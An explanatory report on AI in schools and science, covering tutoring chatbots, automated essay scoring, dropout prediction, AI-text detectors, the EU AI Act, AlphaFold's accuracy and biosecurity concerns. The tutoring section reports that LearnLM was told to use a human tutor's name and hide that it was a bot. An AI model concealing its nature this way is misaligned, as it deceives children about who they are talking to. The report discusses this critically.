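A classic tutoring program can't help with anything its developers didn't prepare for. It can mark an answer wrong and show a stored hint, but if the pupil doesn't understand the hint, it can't find out why. It may also overestimate a pupil's mastery of a skill and move the pupil on too soon. Its mistakes are fairly easy to investigate, because a teacher or researcher can look up the skill list, the stored hints and every update to the mastery estimate.

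A chatbot can respond to a pupil's own explanation, but it may state something false, and a pupil still learning the subject is poorly equipped to notice. A correct response can also do harm by giving the answer away, and a test of factual accuracy would not detect this. If developers stop the chatbot from giving answers, it may annoy pupils by asking too many questions, as LearnLM sometimes did, or pupils may ignore it.

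Developers can combine the two designs. Each wrong option in Eedi's multiple-choice questions corresponds to a common misconception, so the platform could give LearnLM the correct answer and the pupil's probable misconception. LearnLM then had to discuss one known mistake on one known problem. This narrow task probably helps explain its low error rate. Google and Eedi warn that the results may not carry over to subjects such as history or literature, where many questions have no single right answer.

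### Whether a teacher can supervise 30 pupils

In the LearnLM trial, a qualified teacher checked every message from the tutor before the pupil saw it. This is the strictest form of professional oversight, but one teacher couldn't provide it for a whole class chatting at once. A typical chat included about eight messages from the tutor over five minutes, so a teacher with 30 pupils would have to approve about 47 messages a minute.

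Google and Eedi ran a small simulation of how many chats a tutor could handle, with six tutors working and six others playing pupils. Tutors could manage an average of 2.3 chats at once on their own and 3.5 when LearnLM wrote drafts for them. At the higher rate, 30 simultaneous chats would need nine supervisors.

Pupils don't all get stuck at the same moment, so the number of chats per hour may be a more useful measure than the number at once. LearnLM raised it only from about 35 to 41, because tutors handled more chats at once but each supervised chat took longer. At about 41 chats an hour, a teacher who did nothing else would have time for one or two with each of 30 pupils. Even this is optimistic, since the simulation measured the point at which tutors pressed a help button or left a pupil waiting for more than a minute, and few people could work at that limit for a whole lesson.

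Close supervision also removes most of the savings. The estimated cost per chat fell only from £1.00 to £0.86, of which less than half a penny was for the AI. It is also uncertain whether tutors would catch most errors, because the researchers didn't plant mistakes to test this, as others have done with doctors. A tutor who approves three-quarters of drafts unchanged may start to read them less carefully.

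A teacher could realistically supervise less strictly, for example by setting limits in advance, reading a sample of chats and watching a dashboard for pupils who are stuck. GPT Tutor's preset restrictions avoided most of the harm of GPT Base without a teacher approving each message. In the Khanmigo trial, teachers had a dashboard and groups of only about four to eight pupils, but most pupils still didn't ask the chatbot for help. Prompting them more may not be enough. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study of a reading program in American elementary schools in which human tutors got pupils to use the program more, but the pupils' reading didn't improve.

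Pupils also need to know whether a person is there. LearnLM's instructions were to use a human tutor's name and not reveal that it was a bot. Pupils had agreed beforehand that their tutors might use AI, and a person took responsibility for every message. Without that person, a chatbot following the same instructions would deceive children.

England may soon have to decide how much supervision AI tutoring needs. In *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, the Department for Education promises to make such tools available to schools by the end of 2027, after testing them with teachers. Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, notes that it is still unclear how involved human tutors and teachers will be. The government cites evidence that one-to-one tutoring speeds up learning by about five months, but the tutors in those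 studies were human. If pupils mostly use the new tools alone, the Khanmigo trial is probably a better guide to the results.

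## Software that grades students, flags cheating and predicts dropout

A wrong exam mark, a false accusation of cheating or a misleading "high risk" label can harm a pupil much more than a tutoring program's mistakes usually do. The programs that make these judgements are narrow in much the same way as the retinal program, since they take in an essay or a school record and return a score, but it is often harder to tell whether the score is right.

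### How software learns to mark essays

In December 2023, Texas began using a computer to mark written answers in its state tests, known as STAAR. A redesign had increased the number of written answers at least sixfold. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year.

Developers train grading software to predict the marks people gave to earlier answers from features of the text. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* lists features such as spelling, grammar, paragraphing and sentence variety, and others related to meaning. Pupils can earn up to six points for the ideas in an essay and four for conventions such as grammar. Two human markers normally contribute half the points each, so the software has a separate model to imitate each marker.

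The state trained the engine on answers from earlier tests, then retrained it on between 2,515 and 8,144 new essays per question. The state held back some of these essays to check the results. The retrained engine then rescored every answer.

People also marked 28% of the 9.7 million answers, and their marks replaced the engine's. The system chose some of these answers at random and others because they looked unusual or the engine had low confidence in its score. The markers couldn't see the engine's score, which protects against the automation bias found in breast screening.

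### Agreement with human markers

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays that get the same score from the engine and from people. Quadratic weighted kappa also takes account of how far apart the scores are:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of essays that people scored $i$ and the engine scored $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them awards each score. A gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance.

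The table gives the range across the eight essay questions in spring 2024, for the ideas score only.

| | Random sample | Low-confidence essays |
|---|---|---|
| Engine matches the human total (0 to 6) | 49–59% | 33–50% |
| Engine is at least two points away | 7–13% | 10–29% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.86–0.92 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Two people match each other (0 to 3 each) | 60–69% | 49–63% |

The engine gave the same total as the human markers only about half the time, even with a kappa of about 0.9. Most of the differences were a single point. Human markers often disagree too, and on the 0 to 3 scale each of the engine's models matched a human marker about as often as two human markers matched each other.

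The engine was fairly good at identifying essays it was likely to score inaccurately. Human reviewers changed the ideas score on between half and two-thirds of the low-confidence essays. Some of those changes reflect ordinary disagreement between human scorers, because they also agreed less with each other on these essays.

### Why agreement is not validity

A mark is valid if it reflects how well the pupil writes. Agreement with human markers shows only that the software reproduces their marks, including any mistakes they tend to share. The software may also produce those marks by measuring the wrong thing. If good essays tend to be long, software that rewards length will agree quite well with human markers until pupils learn to pad their essays.

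In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, used a program called the Babel Generator to show that commercial scoring software gave high marks to grammatical nonsense. To test whether the scores are valid, researchers need other evidence, such as how the software scores essays designed to fool it, or how pupils' marks compare with their writing in other settings.

Agreement figures can also leave out some of the most consequential decisions. The Texas software gave zero to about a tenth of essays, roughly 320,000, without sending them to a human marker. Most had eight words or fewer, or consisted mainly of text copied from the test. These zeros are probably right in most cases, but the agreement figures exclude them and so can't be used to check them.

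Defender Network argued that a rise in zero scores on essays contradicted the state's claim that the engine marks much as people do. On the spring 2024 essays marked by both the engine and people, the engine's average ideas score was slightly higher than the human average for seven of the eight questions. So the engine doesn't seem to have been harsh on those essays, but the comparison can't rule out a problem with the automatic zeros.

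The state also checked whether the engine performed equally well for different groups of pupils. On the essays, it met its targets for every group, including pupils still learning English. On the two-point short answers, it missed a target for boys on one of the eight questions and for pupils learning English on one. These checks show that the engine treats groups much as human markers do, so they are reassuring only if the human markers are fair.

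Texas has also found scoring mistakes that didn't involve its engine. The Texas Tribune reports that experts regraded some answers after an annual review, and this raised the official ratings of nine schools and five districts. The state said the engine hadn't scored any of those answers.

### How a teacher found the Massachusetts error

Massachusetts also uses software to mark essays in its state tests, the MCAS. In grades 3 to 8, the computer gives the first score and people check 10% of the essays, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025). In grade 10, the computer and a person each give every essay one score.

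In 2025 a technical fault caused an AI system to give wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 MCAS essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The errors affected 145 districts.

Schools receive preliminary results and have a period each summer to report discrepancies. In mid-July a teacher in Lowell noticed scores that looked wrong. One essay had received 0 out of 7 but got 6 when someone re-marked it. The testing contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches of others. It had resolved the problem by early August, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*.

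Human review worked well here, but only because a teacher could compare the essay with its score. Random checks are much less suited to finding a fault this rare. People checking 10% of all the essays would have read about 75,000 and seen roughly 140 of the faulty scores, many of which might have looked like ordinary disagreement between markers. A six-point gap should stand out, but only to someone who reads that essay. Checking every essay, as in grade 10, makes people much more likely to notice it.

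### Predicting who will drop out

Early warning systems predict which pupils are unlikely to finish high school, so that schools can help them in time. About half of the American public schools in a government survey had one by 2015. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ran from 2012 to 2023 and used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, attendance, race and family income. Its main output was a label of low, moderate or high risk.

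*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 pupils whose later graduation records were available.

| Label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 83% | nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | under 70% |

The system had an AUROC of 0.80, so it ranked pupils reasonably well. But its scores were badly calibrated and consistently understated the chance of graduating. More than two-thirds of the pupils it labelled high risk graduated on time. That error rate is tolerable if the label brings extra tutoring, but much less so if it leads teachers to expect less of a pupil.

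Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing almost identical pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. Being labelled high risk rather than moderate risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6). Being labelled moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points. Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

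These results don't show that the system failed. An increase of five points would be very worthwhile, and the study was too imprecise to distinguish that from no effect. The comparison also measures only the effect of the label near the cut-off. If schools helped pupils on both sides of the cut-off equally, the system could have done good that this method would miss.

Still, there are good reasons to expect a small effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and kept no systematic record of what the schools did. About a third of districts didn't regularly log in to see the scores. Even a perfect prediction can't help a pupil if the school has no tutor or counsellor to spare. An earlier randomised trial of another warning system in 73 schools found slightly less chronic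 absence after a year, but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

### Why school-level information did nearly as well

Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models. One used everything known about each pupil, and the other used only facts about the school and district, such as size, budget and local income. Of the 11% of pupils whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time. The figure for the school-level model's top 11% was 68%.

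School-level information predicts dropout well in Wisconsin because the state is highly segregated by income and race. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all dropouts.

The researchers argue that the remaining gap doesn't matter for targeting help. If a programme raises every pupil's chance of graduating by five points, it will produce as many extra graduates in a group where 68% would have graduated without it as in one where 61% would have. This assumes the programme works equally well for both groups. If it instead prevents a fixed share of dropouts, using the full model would produce about a fifth more extra graduates, because its group contains 39 pupils per 100 who would otherwise drop out, compared with 32 in the other group.

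A school-level system would also overlook struggling pupils in successful schools. But it needs less personal data and points to remedies, such as smaller classes, that an individual score does not. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". He and his colleagues caution against applying the result to places with different patterns of segregation, such as New York City.

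### Unequal false alarms in Wisconsin

*False Alarm*, a 2023 investigation by Todd Feathers for The Markup, reported that the state's own analysis had found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils than for White pupils.

Perdomo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Among pupils whose real graduation rate was 80%, the system gave White pupils a score of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. Both scores underestimated the chance of graduating, but the error was larger for White pupils. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils who were equally at risk.

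Both findings could be correct if the state's figure is the share of eventual graduates who had been flagged. Suppose a system flags 300 of 1,000 pupils in one group, of whom 210 graduate, and 50 of 1,000 in another, of whom 40 graduate. The flag is wrong for 70% of flagged pupils in the first group and 80% in the second. But if nearly all the unflagged pupils graduate, a graduate in the first group is more than five times as likely to have been flagged as one in the second. Which inequality matters more depends on whether being flagged mainly leads to help or stigma.

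School counsellors could use their own judgement about the labels, but without records of what they did, nobody can tell whether they corrected many mistakes. In October 2023, Wisconsin's education department withdrew the scores from schools while it considered other tools (Wisconsin DPI, 2023). The scores were still unavailable in August 2026, according to the department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*.

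### False positives in AI-text detectors

Detectors of AI-written text estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Many early ones relied on how predictable the words were, since language models tend to choose likely words, but people writing in a second language often do too.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Using ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays lowered the rate to about 12%. The sample was small and the detectors are now old, so the 61% figure is weak evidence about current products, but it is still worth checking whether new detectors penalize limited vocabulary.

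Newer detectors can do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found a false-positive rate close to zero for one commercial detector, Pangram, and far higher rates for an older open-source one. The study used texts such as news articles, reviews and résumés, so it is only indirect evidence about student essays.

The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* gives a false-positive rate of 0.7% for the detector made by Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use. The test used 800,000 papers from before 2019, when students could hardly have used a chatbot. This is a sensible way to collect essays written without AI, but an average can hide a much higher rate among some students.

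Even a detector with a low false-positive rate can flag many honest students. If 10,000 students each submit one honest essay, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate will wrongly flag about 100 of them. A student who submits 30 honest essays during a degree would have about a 26% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose style resembles a chatbot's will tend to write that way in every essay. The risk is therefore likely to be lower than this for most students and much higher for a few.

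### What happened at Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). The university called these figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. If the 6,000 total and the dismissal rate were both right, about 1,500 cases were dismissed. Some of those would have had nothing to do with AI, and a dismissal doesn't prove that the student was innocent.

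One of the accused was a final-year nursing student named Madeleine. The university took six months to clear her, and in the meantime her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this is partly why she wasn't offered a graduate position. The detector attributed 84% of a paramedic student's essay to AI. When he asked for more evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting.

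The university said it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. But Bergin saw emails and documents indicating that staff regularly relied on the report alone. Staff had also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective, more than a year after it first learned of problems.

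Human review cleared some innocent students, but too slowly to prevent all the harm. An accusation can be distressing even when the student is eventually cleared. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a survey of 22 students about their experience of being investigated for misconduct of any kind. The sample was small, and students who had found the experience especially distressing may have been more willing to take part.

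Appeals against a detector are also harder to decide than appeals against an essay mark. A second marker can read a disputed essay and judge its quality, as happened in Lowell, but can't reliably tell from the text alone who wrote it. Drafts, version histories or a conversation about the essay would help more, but asking for them can force students to prove their innocence.

Turnitin warns against using its report as the only basis for action against a student, and the University of Melbourne has a similar rule. But students and tutors there told Farrago, a student magazine, that staff sometimes treat a flag as evidence. The University of Sydney has instead tried to make detection less important by allowing AI in some assessments and not in others.

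### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk and places extra duties on the companies that make these systems and the organisations that use them. Its list for education covers systems intended to:

- decide who gets into a school or course, or assign people to one
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning
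- assess what level of education someone should receive or can access
- monitor pupils and detect prohibited behaviour during tests

Essay-scoring software falls under the second item. It is less clear whether the list covers the other two tools. The last item applies to tests, so it may not cover a cheating detector that checks ordinary coursework. The list doesn't mention dropout prediction by name, but a dropout score might still count if a school used it to decide what education a pupil should get.

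The Act makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a "narrow procedural task". Sorting essays by subject might qualify. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles individuals, even if its only output is a single number.

Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also help these people guard against automation bias. Schools and universities that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. At Australian Catholic University, students complained that the staff they met knew little about their degrees.

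Schools must also tell pupils when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. A pupil significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. The Act doesn't itself give pupils a right to have an essay marked again.

The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. This would stop a school from using webcams to judge from pupils' faces whether they are frustrated. The ban applies to systems that use biometric data such as faces and voices, so it probably doesn't cover software that looks for signs of frustration in a pupil's typed answers.

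The emotion-recognition ban has applied since February 2025, but most duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. They were due in August 2026, until an amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. The rules for the educational uses listed above will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

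## Protein structure prediction and the experiments that check it

Structure prediction has a much better reference standard than essay marking or cheating detection, because a laboratory can measure a protein's shape and compare it with the prediction.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Most proteins must fold into a particular three-dimensional shape to do their job, and the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, largely determines that shape. Researchers can read a sequence from a gene quickly and cheaply, but measuring the shape is slow. In X-ray crystallography, they grow crystals of the protein, record how the crystals scatter X-rays, calculate a map of where the electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms to the map. They then deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

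### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. The program first collects similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up. This helps, as *Starting at Go* explains, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, even if they are far apart along the chain. So two positions that keep changing together are probably close in space.

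AlphaFold 2 can also use known structures of related proteins as templates. One neural network, the Evoformer, identifies which amino acids are related in space and in evolution, and a second network turns this into a three-dimensional model. The program then feeds its output back in three times to refine it, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

AlphaFold 2 relies on patterns in evolution and in known structures rather than simulating the physical process of folding, so it tends to do worse on proteins with few known relatives.

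### Why CASP is an unusually strong test

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) is a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have not yet made public. Entrants receive the sequences and submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the experimental results. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, call the contest doubly blind, which normally means that entrants don't know the experimental structures and assessors don't know whose predictions they are scoring.

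In most external validation, the answers exist before the test begins, so they can leak into a model's training data, and developers can choose a test set that suits their model. CASP prevents both problems, and its results are easy to compare because all entrants work on the same proteins. Its main weakness is that a new protein may closely resemble one already in the archive. The contest is also fairly small, with 101 targets in 2024, and it measures how accurate predictions are, not whether they help research.

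According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, predictions improved slowly until 2016, and difficult proteins remained out of reach. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 won the CASP14 prediction contest with a total score of 244.0, while the runner-up scored 92.1. The median score for the best prediction of each target rose above 90 out of 100. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

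*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 2024 round, in which most of the successful methods used some version of AlphaFold. Distances here are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

| What entrants predicted | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
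| Single proteins | For most, probably as close to experiment as measurement error allows |
| Several proteins bound together | Average score of about 0.8 out of 1 for finding the right contacts |
| Drug-like molecules bound to proteins | AlphaFold 3 was within about 1 Å in roughly half of cases |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | One accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape, among ten targets |
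| RNA | Poor unless a related structure was already known |

*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classifies more than 30% of the protein complexes as highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of these correctly. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially hard to predict, probably because the two partners have not evolved together and so leave no shared pattern.

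The experimental answers aren't perfect either. In 2024, an assessor used predictions to suggest improvements to three of the measured structures.

### Reading the two confidence scores

AlphaFold gives each residue (amino acid in the chain) a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, that estimates how accurately it has placed the residue relative to its neighbours. A score above 90 means very high confidence. Between 70 and 90, the backbone of the chain is probably right, but the side chains that stick out from it may be wrong. Scores of 50 to 70 mean low confidence, and scores below 50 mean very low confidence.

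A low score doesn't always mean AlphaFold has failed. Some stretches of protein, called intrinsically disordered regions, have no fixed shape to predict. About 42% of residues in human proteins score below 70, and many of them are probably in such regions.

The second output, predicted aligned error, covers pairs of residues. It estimates how far out of place, in ångströms, one residue would be if you aligned the predicted and true structures at the other. Researchers usually view these values as a square heat map.

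A protein might have two compact parts joined by a flexible link. Every residue in both parts could have a pLDDT of 95, with a predicted aligned error of 2 Å within each part and 25 Å between them. A researcher could then trust the predicted shape of each part, but not how the two are positioned relative to each other. The prediction would be good enough for studying a pocket inside one part, but not a groove between the two.

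### How often confident predictions are wrong

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions for 102 proteins with electron density maps from crystallography. The researchers calculated the maps without using the models in the archive, so the maps could show which was right when a prediction and an archived model disagreed. The archived models fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. If anything, the method favoured AlphaFold, because the researchers used its predictions as a starting point for calculating the maps.

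They also measured how far the predicted backbone was from the archived model at each level of confidence. The last row compares pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals.

| pLDDT | Median error | More than 2 Å out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

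The confidence score is informative, since errors grow as it falls. But 86% of residues scored above 90, so this most confident group contained roughly two-thirds of the large errors. A researcher who checks only the low-scoring regions would miss most of them.

The pLDDT score estimates local accuracy, but Terwilliger and colleagues aligned whole chains before measuring errors, so their comparison is partly an unfair test of pLDDT. If one part of a protein has the right shape but sits at a slightly wrong angle, all its residues can count as errors. Predicted aligned error should reveal this problem, which is a good reason to look at both scores.

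Side chains matter in drug design because they often directly touch the drug. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of predicted side chains pointed in a different direction from those in the archived model, and 7% clearly conflicted with the map. For pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. Terwilliger and colleagues also checked 733 residues discussed by name in the original papers, presumably because they were important. The conflict rate was again 7%, so the predictions were no more reliable for these residues.

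### What high confidence does not promise

A confident prediction may show only one of a protein's shapes. Fold-switching proteins, for example, have two quite different ones. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes a test on 92 of these proteins whose alternative shapes were in AlphaFold's training data. AlphaFold's success rate was only 35%, even though the researchers generated about 300,000 structures. It succeeded on one of seven proteins outside the training data, but that sample is too small to show that it does worse on such proteins. Better evidence of memorisation is that AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicted shapes that contradicted strong evolutionary signals in its input.

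High confidence doesn't even guarantee that the protein exists. Gene-finding software sometimes reports a protein that no cell makes. Orr and Bateman (2026), in *Folding the unfoldable 2*, gave spurious sequences to three programs. For those of 50 amino acids or fewer, the average confidence score (pLDDT) was 71 with AlphaFold 2 and 81 with AlphaFold 3. The scores separated real proteins from spurious ones much better when sequences were longer than 100 amino acids. A short chain can easily form a simple helix, so a good local score is probably weak evidence that the sequence is real.

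AlphaFold 2 also does not account for drugs or other small molecules that may bind to a protein and change its shape. Its successor is designed to predict these interactions directly.

### AlphaFold 3 and unfamiliar complexes

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins bind to each other, to DNA and RNA, and to small molecules. It uses a diffusion model, which starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement. It is still narrow AI, but its task is much broader than AlphaFold 2's, and for many kinds of complex it has far fewer known structures to learn from.

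On PoseBusters, a common test set, AlphaFold 3 placed up to 80.5% of drug-like molecules within 2 Å of their true position. But Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* that 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters were similar to ones in the training data. They built a harder test from 2,600 complexes released after the training cut-off and scored each for its similarity to the closest training example. AlphaFold 3 and three other models (Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix) all did much worse as similarity fell.

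Škrinjar and colleagues first tested whether unfamiliar complexes were simply harder to predict. They gave the protein's true shape to a conventional docking program, which uses physics-based scoring. The program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the unfamiliar ones weren't inherently more difficult. The researchers then found the most similar training example for each complex and placed the new molecule in the same position. On familiar complexes, this copying did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3. It isn't a practical method, because they needed the true answer to choose the example, but it shows how much a model could achieve by memorising.

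A later release date doesn't guarantee a fair test, because about three-quarters of the molecules in the new complexes bound in much the same way as something in the training data. Similar data leakage affects other sciences too.

Boltz-2, a newer model, was trained on more than 25,000 additional archive entries. More of the test complexes therefore resembled its training data, but it did no better than Boltz-1 on those that still did not. Another version, Boltz-1x, uses physical rules to prevent most impossible structures, such as those with overlapping atoms. These rules make its predictions look more plausible but no more likely to be right.

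### Physically implausible inputs

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether four models change their predictions when a molecule should no longer bind. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They first replaced every amino acid in the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed nearly everything that had held ATP in place. All four models still placed ATP in the site. When the researchers filled the site with a bulky amino acid instead, two of the models still placed ATP entirely inside it, and some predictions had overlapping atoms.

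The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among its confident predictions, it placed the molecule correctly in 78% of cases when the binding site was intact. After they disrupted the site, it still put the molecule in the original position in 42% to 52% of cases, depending on the type of change.

The expected answers in this study come from chemical reasoning, not from experiments on the altered proteins. Replacing a whole binding site is also far more drastic than the single mutations that doctors and biologists usually ask about. But if a model's prediction often stays the same after such a large change, the model probably can't be trusted to predict the effect of a small one. The models did respond to some changes, though. When Masters and colleagues altered a sugar molecule so that it fitted its site less well, Chai-1 moved it out immediately and AlphaFold 3 did so gradually.

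### Where the newest models stand

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* provides the most encouraging recent evidence. It tested three models on molecules that bind to one viral enzyme. AlphaFold 3 put 449 of 489 molecules (92%) in the right area of the binding site, and Chai-1 and Boltz-2 did almost as well. A conventional docking program put 392 (80%) there, even though it had the advantage of starting from a measured structure of the enzyme. The researchers conclude that the models can handle molecules unlike those in their training data. But a molecule can be in the right area without being in the right position, and good results on one enzyme may not carry over to others.

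Results for fats and related molecules are weaker. In *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes*, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 47.2% of 36 complexes that were absent from every model's training data. A conventional program succeeded on 30.5%, but with so few complexes the difference could be due to chance.

The models seem most useful for new molecules that bind to well-studied proteins in familiar ways, as in much of practical drug development. They are much less reliable for new kinds of binding, where a good prediction would be most valuable. More data may help, and OpenBind, a British project, aims to measure 500,000 complexes in five years. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also expect gains from combining these models with physics-based methods, an approach that has already helped with antibodies.

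### Invented structure in disordered regions

A diffusion model can turn random positions into a neat structure even where the real protein has none. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) explains that DeepMind tried to prevent this by adding predictions from an earlier model, which draws disordered regions as long loose loops, to AlphaFold 3's training data. Confidence scores also help identify invented regions, which often have a pLDDT well below 50, according to *AlphaFold 3*, a review of the program.

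The warning doesn't always appear. Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, compared predictions for 72 mostly disordered proteins with experimental records and classed 22% of residues as hallucinations. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines residues where AlphaFold 3 reported high confidence in a region that has no fixed shape with residues where it reported low confidence in a region that has one. Only the first kind is invented structure, and the study doesn't give a separate figure for it.

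*Fold or flop* found that AlphaFold 2 often predicts long helices in regions that experiments have shown to be disordered. AlphaFold 2 doesn't use diffusion, so diffusion isn't the only cause of these errors.

### Why errors usually cost time

A wrong protein structure seldom harms anyone directly, because researchers normally test an idea in the laboratory before anyone relies on it. If a prediction suggests that a molecule will bind to a protein, chemists make the molecule and measure whether it does. A drug then goes through years of further testing before it reaches patients. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as hypotheses and confirming important details by experiment.

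Predictions can also speed up the experiments. X-ray crystallography loses part of the information needed to calculate a map, and researchers can often recover it by starting from a similar structure. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where an AlphaFold prediction worked after every starting model from the archive had failed. The new measurements can then expose errors in the prediction.

*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* warns that wrong predictions can misdirect a drug project and waste a lot of time and money. Laboratory tests reveal the error when a model wrongly predicts that a molecule will bind. But if the model wrongly rejects a useful molecule, researchers may never make it, and so never discover the mistake. The retinal program's missed cases can go unnoticed in much the same way.

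### Misuse of biological design models

Experiments can catch mistakes, but they don't protect against someone who intends to do harm. Deliberate misuse is a greater concern with design models, which propose new biological sequences, than with AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of an existing sequence. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) cites papers warning that computer-aided protein design could threaten biosecurity. A design model can be as narrow as AlphaFold, but restricting it to one task doesn't make it safe if that task is dangerous. Aguirre's proposal to license an expert virology system more strictly, however narrow it is, follows the same reasoning.

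Developers and governments have discussed several safeguards. Developers could leave data about dangerous organisms out of the training set, but this might make a model less useful for legitimate medical research, and others might add the data back if the model is public. Developers could also limit access to approved users, which works only while they keep control of the model. Companies that make DNA to order can check customers' identities and the sequences they request. These checks apply whichever model produced the design, but a customer turned away by one company may find another that doesn't check.

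## Discoveries claimed for narrow models and for general research agents

AlphaFold's predictions are fairly easy to judge because laboratories keep measuring the shapes of new proteins. Claims that AI has discovered a new material, theorem or enzyme can be much harder to check. In 2023, two research teams made such claims for narrow systems in materials science. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made them for general-purpose models in mathematics and biology.

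### What GNoME's 2.2 million crystals were

GNoME, a narrow model from Google DeepMind, predicts the energy of a crystal from the arrangement of its atoms. Its developers generated candidate crystals, often by swapping elements in known ones, and kept those with a low predicted energy. They checked these with slower quantum-mechanical calculations and used the results to train the model further. In 2023 they announced 2.2 million new crystals that they described as stable.

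A crystal is stable in this sense if no mixture of other known compounds, with the same elements in the same proportions, has a lower energy. Suppose the lowest-energy mixture has an energy of −1.00 electronvolts per atom. A new crystal at −1.02 is stable, while one at −0.97 would tend to turn into the mixture. When the developers also considered mixtures containing other new crystals, only about 380,000 of the new crystals were still stable.

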